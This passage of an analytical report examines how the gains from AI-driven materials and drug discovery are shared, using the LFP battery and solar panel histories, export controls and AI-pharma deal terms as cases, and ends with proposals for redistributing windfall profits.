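| New compound with a predicted structure | 3 |
| Predicted structure, but known already or closely related to a known compound | 3 |
| Right composition, different structure | 2 |
| Elements mixed at random | 11 |
| Separated into other compounds | 11 |
| Unclear | 4 |

Some of the failed compounds might form by a slower method. Even so, three out of 34 is far below the 80% that GNoME achieved in simulation. The three successes are GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. Platinum makes up between 63% and 93% of their weight and costs tens of thousands of dollars a kilogram, so any commercial use would have to be very valuable.

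Better filters could prevent many of the failures. An existing model predicts from a compound's formula how likely its elements are to mix at random. It put the risk at 20% or less for all three of the new compounds, and at 50% or more for nine of the ten targets that formed a disordered version of the predicted structure. It would have been much less help with the targets that separated into other compounds, because most of those targets also had low scores.

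Expert knowledge helps too. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier project that stayed within one well-understood chemical family. Its chemists tried to make 16 of their predicted compounds and succeeded with 15. Another group, working on sulfides and selenides, tried to make 15 compounds and failed with all of them.

Newer AI systems have had the same problem. Microsoft's MatterGen designs crystals with properties a chemist specifies, such as a particular stiffness or magnetic strength. Juelsholt (2025), in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, points out that the laboratory obtained a disordered form of its showcase compound, TaCr₂O₆, and Di Gianluca and colleagues trace that form to a 1971 synthesis.

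General-purpose language models can now also search for materials. *Material Discovery Bench*, from the start-up Discovered Materials, tested seven of them on finding materials that conduct heat but not electricity, for use in stacked computer chips. The models found between 1.3 and 4 candidates per run that passed the computer checks. Only one candidate, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a plausible way to make it. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so this result may be out of date.

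### Investors and products

One of GNoME's creators, Ekin Dogus Cubuk, left to found Periodic Labs with Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT. The company raised $300 million in its first funding round and built its own laboratory in California. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), reports Fedus's reasons for building the laboratory. He says published experiments leave out important details and researchers seldom publish failed ones, so a model trained on them learns from a very biased sample.

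Periodic released its first model, Neon, in September 2026. Neon interprets X-ray patterns, the step that caused the A-Lab so much trouble. Fedus said that Periodic's laboratory had quickly produced more data than its scientists could interpret. This complicates the weak-link argument, because in this case the analysis was slower than the experiments. According to Maini, of the investment firm Contrary's research arm, Periodic plans to sell its system to manufacturers, which would let it earn money from improving their materials without building factories.

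Manufacturers own part of CuspAI, a rival. Samsung's venture arm and Hyundai joined a 2025 funding round that valued it at $520 million (Fortune, 2025). In June it was reportedly raising another $400 million (Deutscher, 2026, *AI material discovery startup CuspAI reportedly raising $400M round*). Orbital Industries, another company in the field, reportedly raised $50 million (Kahn, 2026, *Orbital Industries, startup using AI to discover exotic new materials*). SLAC, an American national laboratory, is to lead a federally funded project on the automated discovery of catalysts (SLAC, 2026).

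None of the crystals from GNoME, the A-Lab or MatterGen appears to be on sale yet. AI has got closer to the market by choosing or mixing molecules that suppliers can already make. In January 2025 the American battery company SES AI presented a cell for robots and drones, with an electrolyte that it said AI had helped to discover. A product like this could be valuable, but it is far from a new class of material.

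There is also little good evidence on how much AI helps in company laboratories. A widely quoted 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, reported large gains at an unnamed materials company. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings and asked for it to be withdrawn, so its figures can't be used as evidence.

### From a sample to a factory

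Even a material that works well in the laboratory usually takes years to reach the market. The US government's Materials Genome Initiative, which began in 2011, put the usual time from first research to first use at 10 to 20 years and aimed to halve it.

Much of the delay comes from customers' testing. A carmaker that promises eight years of battery life can't learn from a week of tests whether a new cathode will last that long. It can speed up ageing by heating the cells and charging them quickly, but it still has to check that the results predict how the cells age in normal use. If the supplier then moves production to a larger furnace, the carmaker may want to repeat some of the tests.

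Factories also depend on unpublished knowledge. Two plants can follow the same recipe and get powders that perform differently because of small differences in particle size, moisture or the temperature in one corner of a furnace. Engineers learn to control these differences by running the plant, and their notes are worth a lot to a rival. *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* (Smit and Garcia, 2026) gives scarce data and the complexity of synthesis as the reasons why materials need more than AI alone. Factory records could supply some of the missing data, but they belong to the manufacturers.

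Buyers can keep using the old material, which also limits the price. Suppose a $30,000 electric car has a $5,000 battery pack containing 140 kilograms of cathode powder at $5 a kilogram. The powder costs $700, or 2.3% of the price of the car. If AI halved the cost of the powder and every company in the supply chain passed on the saving, the car would cost $350 less, or about 1%.

A better powder can be worth more than a cheaper one. Suppose a new powder gives the car the same range with 10% fewer cells, which saves $500 a pack. The pack now needs 126 kilograms of powder, so the carmaker could pay almost $9 a kilogram before the old powder became the better deal. It will probably insist on paying less because the new cells might fade early. If there is a 5% chance of that and a replacement costs the carmaker $5,000, the expected cost is $250, half of the saving.

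An inventor who can only license the design may get very little of the $500. A 3% royalty on powder that sells for $5 a kilogram comes to $19 a car, or about 4%. Whether the rest goes to the powder maker, the battery maker, the carmaker or the driver depends on how many competitors each has.

### Lithium iron phosphate

Lithium iron phosphate (LFP) is now one of the most important battery materials, and most of the money from making it has gone to companies that had no part in its discovery. In the mid-1990s Akshaya Padhi and John Goodenough, at the University of Texas at Austin, found that it could work as a cathode. It contains no nickel or cobalt, which are expensive, and is much less likely to catch fire than cathodes containing those metals. But it stores less energy per kilogram and conducts electricity badly. Researchers in Montreal, including Michel Armand, largely solved the problem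 of poor conductivity by coating the particles with carbon.

The patents led to years of lawsuits. The University of Texas accused the Japanese company NTT, whose researcher had worked in Goodenough's laboratory, of taking the idea. NTT settled in 2008 for $30 million. Hydro-Québec, a Canadian power company that had licensed the Texas patents, was in a legal dispute until 2011 with A123 Systems, a start-up from MIT with its own version of the material. A123 had won a US government grant of up to $249 million to build factories. It filed for bankruptcy in 2012, and the Chinese company Wanxiang bought most of the business.

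Hydro-Québec, the University of Montreal, the French research agency CNRS and the German chemical company Süd-Chemie formed a consortium to license their LFP patents. According to industry accounts, Chinese manufacturers could make LFP without paying royalties as long as they sold it only in China. The consortium gave up less than this suggests, because the Chinese patent office had declared one of the consortium's main patents invalid in 2011.

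China turned out to be the best market in which to have permission to sell lithium iron phosphate (LFP) batteries. The government subsidised electric buses and cars, and for several years its rules favoured vehicles with Chinese-made batteries. Manufacturers could therefore build large plants there and improve them while patents discouraged production elsewhere. In 2019 and 2020 CATL and BYD, the two largest Chinese battery makers, introduced packs that fitted the cells together more tightly. This made up for much of LFP's lower energy density and brought it into ordinary cars.

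The main LFP patents expired in 2022, about 25 years after the discovery and just as the market was starting to grow quickly. LFP's share of the world market for electric-car batteries, measured by capacity, rose from less than a fifth in 2020 to nearly half in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency. China made almost all of the world's LFP cathode material. BloombergNEF, a research company, put the average price of an LFP pack at $81 per kilowatt-hour in late 2025, compared with $128 for packs that use nickel, manganese and cobalt.

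After the LFP patents expired, any company could copy the compound, but few outside China could make it as cheaply. Production therefore spread around the world more slowly than it often does after a drug patent expires. When Ford planned an LFP factory in Michigan in 2023, it licensed the technology from CATL, a Chinese company, even though scientists had discovered the material in Texas.

Making the powder was not reliably profitable either. Between late 2022 and August 2025, the Chinese price of LFP powder fell by about 80%, to roughly $4,700 a tonne. Cheaper lithium explains much of the fall, but so many companies had entered the business that, according to a Chinese industry association, producers as a group had lost money for three years. CATL, which buys powder and sells several kinds of finished batteries, made a profit of about $7 billion in 2024. It had scale, long relationships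 with carmakers and its own technology, while the powder makers all sold much the same product.

### Solar cells

Even the large manufacturers of solar panels have few advantages over one another. Bell Labs in the United States built the first practical silicon cell in 1954. American, Japanese and German companies led the industry at different times, and Chinese companies overtook them around 2010. China now has more than 80% of world capacity at every main stage of production.

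Solar panels cost about $2 per watt in 2010 and about 10 cents in 2024 at Chinese prices. New designs contributed to the fall, but so did larger factories, thinner silicon wafers, cheaper equipment and many small improvements in production.

Competition then pushed prices below many companies' total costs. LONGi, one of the largest manufacturers, lost about 8.6 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) in 2024, and several of its main rivals also made large losses. Each company had good reason to keep its factories running, because selling a panel for even slightly more than the cost of its materials and labour brings in cash that an idle plant would not.

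Buyers gained far more than the manufacturers lost. The world installed roughly 600 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024. Panels had cost about 25 cents per watt in 2022, when silicon was scarce, and a 15-cent drop from that price would save buyers $90 billion a year at the 2024 volume. The actual saving is smaller because tariffs kept prices higher in the United States and some other markets.

Chinese taxpayers and investors funded some of the buyers' gain. Local governments offered manufacturers cheap land and loans, and the national government refunded part of the value-added tax on exported panels. It cut that refund from 13% to 9% in December 2024. Prices that depend on subsidies and losses can rise again, although panels would still be very cheap by past standards if every company covered its costs.

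### Users, inventors and producing regions

Cheap panels have made electricity much cheaper to generate. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimated that power from an average new large solar plant cost 46 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and 4.4 cents in 2023. But households don't always get the whole saving. Where gas plants set the market price, the owner of a solar farm can sell at that price and keep the difference, unless it had to bid against other developers for its contract.

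People who buy their own panels benefit more directly. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, according to the energy think tank Ember, largely because homes and businesses wanted to rely less on an expensive and unreliable grid. Elsewhere, installation costs can greatly reduce the benefit. A home system in the United States costs around $3 per watt, of which the panels are only about 30 cents, so free panels would cut the price by just a tenth.

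The inventors of both technologies gained mostly in reputation. Goodenough shared a Nobel Prize in 2019 for his work on lithium-ion batteries, and the $30 million from NTT was tiny compared with the LFP market that followed. In the 1980s Martin Green's group at the University of New South Wales developed PERC, a more efficient solar cell that later dominated the industry, and published its results in 1989. Manufacturers did not adopt the design on a large scale until the 2010s, by which time a 20-year patent from 1989 would have expired. AI could help inventors if it shortened the delay between discovery and mass production, but if it only produced more discoveries, their patents would run out while customers were still testing samples.

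A producing region gains jobs, tax revenue, suppliers and trained engineers. These benefits can be large even when manufacturers make no profit, but they are not secure. Reuters reported in 2025 that five of China's biggest solar companies had cut about 87,000 jobs the year before, nearly a third of their workforce. A region that pays heavily to attract factories may also end up subsidising foreign buyers.

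### Export controls

A producing country also gains control over supply, and China has begun to protect it. In December 2023 it banned the export of technology for making rare-earth magnets, which electric motors and wind turbines use. In July 2025 it began requiring companies to get a government licence before transferring advanced methods of making LFP and similar cathode powders abroad. That rule covers know-how as well as equipment, so a Chinese company may need permission to build an LFP powder plant in Europe or to teach a foreign partner how to run one.

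Such controls hold back foreign competitors, which patents no longer do. Anyone is free to make the LFP compound, but a foreign company that can't hire experienced Chinese partners has to learn the process by trial and error. In Teece's terms, this process knowledge is a specialised complementary asset, and the Chinese government can refuse access to it even though hundreds of companies own parts of it.

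China has used its control of rare earths more forcefully. Tomašev and colleagues list neodymium, dysprosium and gadolinium among the elements with highly concentrated supply. In April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and of magnets containing them. Shipments slowed, and within weeks Ford had to stop production at a Chicago car plant for about a week. Magnets are a very small part of a car's price, but a carmaker that runs out of them can't quickly redesign its motors, so it could lose much more than the magnets cost. In the battery example, the old material limits prices, but that limit disappears when the same supplier provides both the old material and the new one.

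Refusing to sell also encourages customers to find another source. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years, well above the market price at the time. Taxpayers therefore fund part of an alternative supply. Export controls can hurt Chinese companies too, by making it harder for them to earn royalties abroad, as CATL does from Ford.

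AI could weaken this kind of control by finding a good magnet that needs no scarce elements, or by helping engineers outside China work out a manufacturing process faster. Periodic's plan to sell to manufacturers depends on something like the second. But the companies already running the factories have the most production data to train such a system, and for LFP nearly all of those factories are in China.

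## What AI companies and drug makers have agreed to pay each other

A contract between an AI company and a drug maker records what the two sides thought the AI company's work was worth when they signed. It is good evidence of who has the stronger bargaining position now, but it can't show who will eventually profit, because most of the money depends on trials that haven't happened yet.

### Why headline values mislead

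In March Insilico Medicine (2026) announced a deal with Eli Lilly worth up to about $2.75 billion, plus royalties. Lilly got exclusive worldwide rights to a group of Insilico's preclinical drugs, and the companies agreed to work together on targets Lilly would choose. Only $115 million, about 4%, was upfront. BioSpace's *Lilly Doubles Down on Insilico’s AI Medicines, Bets up to $2.75B* pointed out that the companies gave no breakdown of the rest.

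The upfront shares were even smaller in two deals that Isomorphic, Hassabis's drug-design company, signed in January 2024. Lilly paid $45 million upfront, according to Isomorphic Labs (2024). The same day, Isomorphic Labs (2024) announced $37.5 million upfront from Novartis, which also agreed to cover some research costs.

| Deal | Upfront | Most it could pay before royalties | Upfront share | Royalty on sales |
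|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic and Lilly, 2024 | $45 million | $1.75 billion | 2.6% | Up to low double digits |
| Isomorphic and Novartis, 2024 | $37.5 million | $1.24 billion | 3% | Mid-single to low double digits |
| Insilico and Lilly, 2026 | $115 million | $2.75 billion | 4.2% | Tiered, rates not published |
| Nimbus and Takeda, 2022 | $4 billion | $6 billion | 67% | None announced |

A hypothetical deal for one preclinical drug shows how much its headline value can overstate its likely worth. The chances below are based on the historical success rates given earlier, and assume that the drug has a 60% chance of reaching human trials and that half of approved drugs sell well enough to trigger the last payment.

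| Payment | Amount | Chance | Expected amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | $20 million | 100% | $20 million |
| First human trial | $10 million | 60% | $6 million |
| Start of Phase 2 | $20 million | 31% | $6 million |
| Start of Phase 3 | $50 million | 9% | $5 million |
| Approval | $100 million | 5% | $5 million |
| High sales | $300 million | 2% | $7 million |
| Total | $500 million | | $49 million |

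The companies would announce this as a $500 million deal, but the AI company can expect to receive about a tenth of that, and less after discounting for the years it must wait. The $500 million also excludes royalties. If the drug won approval and sold $1 billion a year for ten years, a 10% royalty would bring in $1 billion. With a 5% chance of approval, the expected royalties would be about $50 million, roughly equal to the expected value of all the other payments combined.

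Ordinary biotechnology companies sell early drugs on broadly similar terms, so there is little sign that drug makers pay extra because AI designed the molecule. Isomorphic also didn't obviously get a higher price as it proved itself. After a year of work with Novartis, Isomorphic Labs (2025) announced up to three more programmes on the same financial terms as the original deal.

Takeda paid far more for the psoriasis pill zasocitinib because the drug already had mid-stage (Phase 2) trial results. In December 2022, Takeda agreed to pay Nimbus Therapeutics $4 billion upfront and up to $2 billion more if yearly sales reached certain levels. At historical rates, a drug that has succeeded in Phase 2 has a 53% chance of approval, about 11 times that of the preclinical drug in the example. Zasocitinib also had an unusually large market, so few drugs at that stage would sell for as much.

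The sale is a rare case in which the design software supplier's proceeds are known. Schrödinger, which supplied Nimbus with physics-based software, had co-founded the company and owned shares in it. Schrödinger received about $147 million from the sale, less than 4% of the upfront payment. Most of the rest went to the investors who had paid for the trials.

### Selling access

The simplest way for an AI company to earn money from drug discovery is to charge for its models. Novo Nordisk agreed in September to use Claude Science, Anthropic's workbench for researchers, but disclosed no financial terms, according to Jensen (2026) in *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development*. OpenAI sells a set of life-science models and tools called Rosalind. In October it expanded Rosalind by buying Orchestra Bio, whose software helps drug companies coordinate their projects.

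Sally Epstein, of the investment firm Cambridge Innovation Capital, argues that this kind of income is limited because a customer won't pay more for an AI system than it used to pay for the people or software the system replaces. At the drug developer Enveda, one of Anthropic's partners, Claude cut the human time needed to review 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents from more than 25 hours to under three, according to 龙 in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药*. If a reviewer costs $100 an hour, that saves about $2,200, and by Epstein's argument Enveda would not pay more than that for the job.

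The most an AI company can charge is higher when the work is delaying a drug. Claude also took four hours to draft a regulatory document that would normally take people about three months. By the earlier cost figures, finishing a drug one month sooner saves about $21 million in capital costs, far more than the writer's salary. But if several models can write the document, their owners will compete on price and Enveda will keep most of the saving.

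### Taking a share of the results

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, set out a more ambitious plan in January. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), she wrote that licensing, agreements based on intellectual property and outcome-based pricing "will share in the value created" as AI moves into fields such as drug discovery. Many readers took this to mean that OpenAI would claim part of whatever its users discovered.

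The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries* reports that Kevin Weil of OpenAI denied the company would claim ownership of what users discover. He said large organisations had expressed interest in such partnerships but "that's not something we're doing today". Any future deal would be a special agreement with a company and would not affect individual users.

An AI company and a drug maker could both have good reasons to sign a deal that ties more of the payment to success. The drug maker would pay less for the many projects that fail, and the AI company would get much more from the few that succeed. The deal suits an AI company with enough money to wait a decade and enough projects to survive a long run of failures. The company also needs a model that is clearly better than its rivals', or the drug maker will choose a rival that charges a flat fee.

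Insilico earns far more from drugs than from software. *当AI开始寻找新药* (滕 and 王, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $106.3 million in the first half of 2026, 97% of it from drug discovery and development. Everything else, including software, brought in about $3 million. Revenue from deals is also erratic. Insilico's fell by 34.5% in 2025, then almost quadrupled year on year in the first half of 2026.

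A software license can still lead to a larger deal. Lilly licensed Insilico's software in 2023, signed a $100 million partnership with the company in November 2025, and reached the $2.75 billion agreement four months later, according to Fierce Biotech's *Lilly further embraces Insilico’s AI tech*.

### Owning the drugs

Anthropic has gone furthest of the general AI companies towards developing drugs itself. In April it bought Coefficient Bio, a start-up founded the previous autumn, for about $400 million, according to Muppidi and Palazzolo's *Anthropic Acquires Startup Coefficient Bio for About $400 Million*. That is more than three times what Lilly paid upfront for Insilico's whole group of drugs. Coefficient had been developing a platform for AI to plan drug research, and its staff joined Anthropic. Skilled teams therefore seem to be scarcer than promising molecules, and the founders and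 early investors of such teams have already been paid.

In July Anthropic bought Mithril Medicine, whose only employee was its founder, Cody Tranbarger. He had used Claude to manage contracts and experiments at 11 outside laboratories. In under 18 months he took a treatment for a rare childhood muscular dystrophy from an idea to tests in mice, with encouraging early results. One person could not easily have managed work at so many laboratories before, so AI may let very small companies own drugs. But Tranbarger sold his company long before the expensive trials began.

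Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set up a biology laboratory by September. Anthropic confirmed its own drug programmes the following month in *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026). 龙 reports that Anthropic expects human trials to begin no earlier than late 2028. Ellis-Taitt points out in *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers* (2026) that the progress report came out a day after the company filed to sell shares to the public. Anthropic therefore had good reason to choose its most impressive results. Ellis-Taitt also quotes Edward Kliphuis, an investor at Sofinnova, who expects a leading AI company to buy a drug company in 2027.

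Isomorphic Labs has raised much more money than its partners have paid it upfront. Taylor (2026) reports in *Isomorphic Labs raises $5B series C months after $2.1B round* that the company announced a $5 billion round in November, after raising $2.1 billion in May. The two rounds total 86 times the upfront payments from Lilly and Novartis in 2024. Isomorphic plans to spend some of the money on trials, and it has its own programmes in cancer and immune diseases.

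Isomorphic didn't publish its valuation, but Bloomberg had reported that it was seeking a valuation of about $50 billion, according to *Isomorphic Labs Raised $5 Billion in a Series C* (2026). To earn 10% a year on $50 billion, investors would eventually need profits of $5 billion a year. If all of that came from 10% royalties, partners would have to sell $50 billion of Isomorphic's drugs a year, nearly three times what Humira sold in 2017. The investors must expect either many successful drugs or a much larger share of each one than the 2024 contracts provide.

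Isomorphic could get a larger share through its deal with Merck, announced two days after the funding. Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026) reports that Isomorphic can choose to pay part of the development costs in return for higher royalties. Merck will supply data to help Isomorphic's system design drugs against one cancer target, and will handle all the testing, manufacturing and sales. The companies did not disclose the upfront payment.

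Such an option is worth much more if Isomorphic can wait for trial results before using it. Suppose it could pay $100 million to raise its royalty from 10% to 15% on a drug that would sell $1 billion a year for ten years. The extra royalty would total $500 million if the drug won approval. Before human trials, with a 5% chance of approval, the extra royalty is worth about $25 million, far less than the $100 million price. After a successful Phase 2, it is worth about $265 million. The companies haven't said when Isomorphic has to decide.

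### Drug makers with their own AI

Drug makers can also bargain harder if they can do the design work themselves. Lilly has built a supercomputer with the chip maker Nvidia, and in January the two companies announced a $1 billion project to connect AI models with automated laboratories. In 2025 Lilly also began letting smaller companies use models trained on its own research data. In exchange, they provide data from their own experiments, which Lilly can use to improve the models.

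This last arrangement could matter more than the supercomputer, because any large company can rent computing power but only Lilly can sell the data from its decades of failed experiments. Merck's data play a similar role in its deal with Isomorphic. EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* notes that large drug makers have their own AI discovery tools and may worry about an AI supplier that also develops medicines. Customers may be less willing to share their best data with such a supplier.

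### What could concentrate the gains

The need for computing power favours large AI companies and their suppliers. Friar calls computing power "the scarcest resource in AI" and reports that OpenAI's capacity grew 9.5-fold between 2023 and 2025, while its revenue grew about tenfold. Part of what a drug maker pays for AI therefore goes to data centres and chip makers.

Competition authorities have examined large technology companies' partnerships with AI developers, though not in drug design in particular. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had to spend much of the money invested by Microsoft, Amazon and Google on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that these partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and skilled workers. In 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority counted more than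 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few technology companies. It later decided that Google's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for a merger investigation.

Investment in AI drug design is concentrated too. Drug-discovery start-ups had raised $23.2 billion in 2026 by mid-November, according to *Isomorphic Labs Raised $5 Billion in a Series C*. If that total includes both of Isomorphic's rounds, Isomorphic received about 31% of it.

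Owners can also restrict access to their best models. DeepMind and Isomorphic published AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with drugs and other molecules, in May 2024 without its code. After scientists protested, the companies released the code that November, but only for non-commercial use. In February 2026, Isomorphic reported that its private successor to AlphaFold 3 was more than twice as accurate on a set of difficult cases. Some restrictions are for safety. Anthropic allows only organisations it has checked to use its strongest models for biology with fewer safeguards, because others might use them to cause harm. An unknown start-up may still find it harder to get that access than a large drug company.

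### What could spread them

Other developers soon produced alternatives to AlphaFold 3. In the same month that the AlphaFold 3 code came out, MIT researchers released Boltz-1, which is similarly accurate and free for companies to use. Its successor, Boltz-2, also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind to its target. OpenFold, a consortium of universities and companies, has released a free model too. Several drug makers, including AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson, are training a version of it on their private data without showing the data to one another. That version will benefit the members rather than the public.

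A good free model limits the price of a better one. In the earlier example, an AI system saved developers 500 on each successful drug. If a free model saved 400, the owner of the better system could charge at most 100. The owner could charge more if its system saved much more than the free one, so Isomorphic's private successor could be very valuable if it performs as well on new drugs as it did in the company's tests.

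AI companies also have many competitors. BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch* reports that Earendil Labs, which has used AI to start more than 40 drug programmes, raised $787 million from investors including Sanofi and Pfizer. At Divergence Labs, another of Anthropic's partners, Claude produced about 35,000 antibody designs for a food allergy treatment in roughly a month, with almost no help. In early tests, three of the designs removed an allergy-causing antibody from immune cells better than the standard drug. 滕 and 王 argue that as such candidates multiply, large drug makers will have more choice and may not pay more for each one.

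Chinese biotechnology companies, which often don't rely on AI, have further increased the number of sellers. By one industry count, they were the sellers in about 30% of the 2024 deals in which large drug makers paid at least $50 million upfront, up from almost none five years earlier. In 2025 Pfizer paid the Chinese company 3SBio $1.25 billion upfront for a cancer antibody already in human trials, almost 11 times what Lilly paid upfront for Insilico's preclinical drugs. An AI company with an untested molecule therefore has to compete with companies that can run early trials quickly and cheaply.

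Shared data could also help newcomers. In October Biohub, a non-profit research organisation, announced a life-science project with about $1.8 billion in funding, computing and data. 滕 and 王 report that DeepMind, Meta and Isomorphic are contributing a combined $300 million. If the results are open to everyone, they will weaken the advantage of private data. But patients will pay less only if more approved drugs compete.

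### Plans to share a windfall

Some proposals would let the gains concentrate and then redistribute them. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. In their example, a company would owe nothing on yearly profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that.

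With world output at about $120 trillion, the first threshold is $120 billion. A company with $200 billion in profits would owe $800 million, or 0.4% of its profits. One with $2.4 trillion would owe about $250 billion. A company might make such a promise now because it would cost nothing unless the company became enormously rich. No leading AI company has announced signing one. The clause wouldn't lower the price of a drug, so patients who couldn't afford it would benefit only if the money went towards treating them.

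OpenAI once had a related rule that limited investors' returns and assigned anything above the limit to its non-profit parent. It dropped the limit when it restructured in October 2025. The parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% in the company and pledged $25 billion, partly for curing diseases. That December the foundation announced its first large set of grants, $40.5 million for 208 American non-profits. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. These commitments could become very large, but the donors will choose who benefits.

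Governments could ask for a return on the research they fund. Scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, invented the prostate cancer drug enzalutamide with help from federal grants. In 2016 the university, its inventors and a research charity sold their royalties for $1.14 billion, of which the university got about $520 million. American patients still faced very high prices. Some asked the government to use its legal power to license other manufacturers, but it refused in 2023. A public return can therefore enrich a university without lowering the drug's price for the taxpayers who funded it. Britain has instead invested in Isomorphic through its Sovereign AI Fund, so British taxpayers will gain if the company does.

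The UN's Cali Fund, launched in February 2025, seeks payments from companies that profit from digital records of genetic sequences, including by training AI on them. Many of the plants, animals and microbes behind these records come from poorer countries. The suggested payment is 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue, and at least half of the money is meant for indigenous peoples and local communities. Lilly alone would pay about $98 million a year at its latest quarterly rate of sales. Supporters hoped to raise up to $1 billion a year, but the first contribution, from the British start-up TierraViva AI, was $1,000. Payments are voluntary unless a country makes them compulsory, and the United States has never joined the treaty behind the fund.
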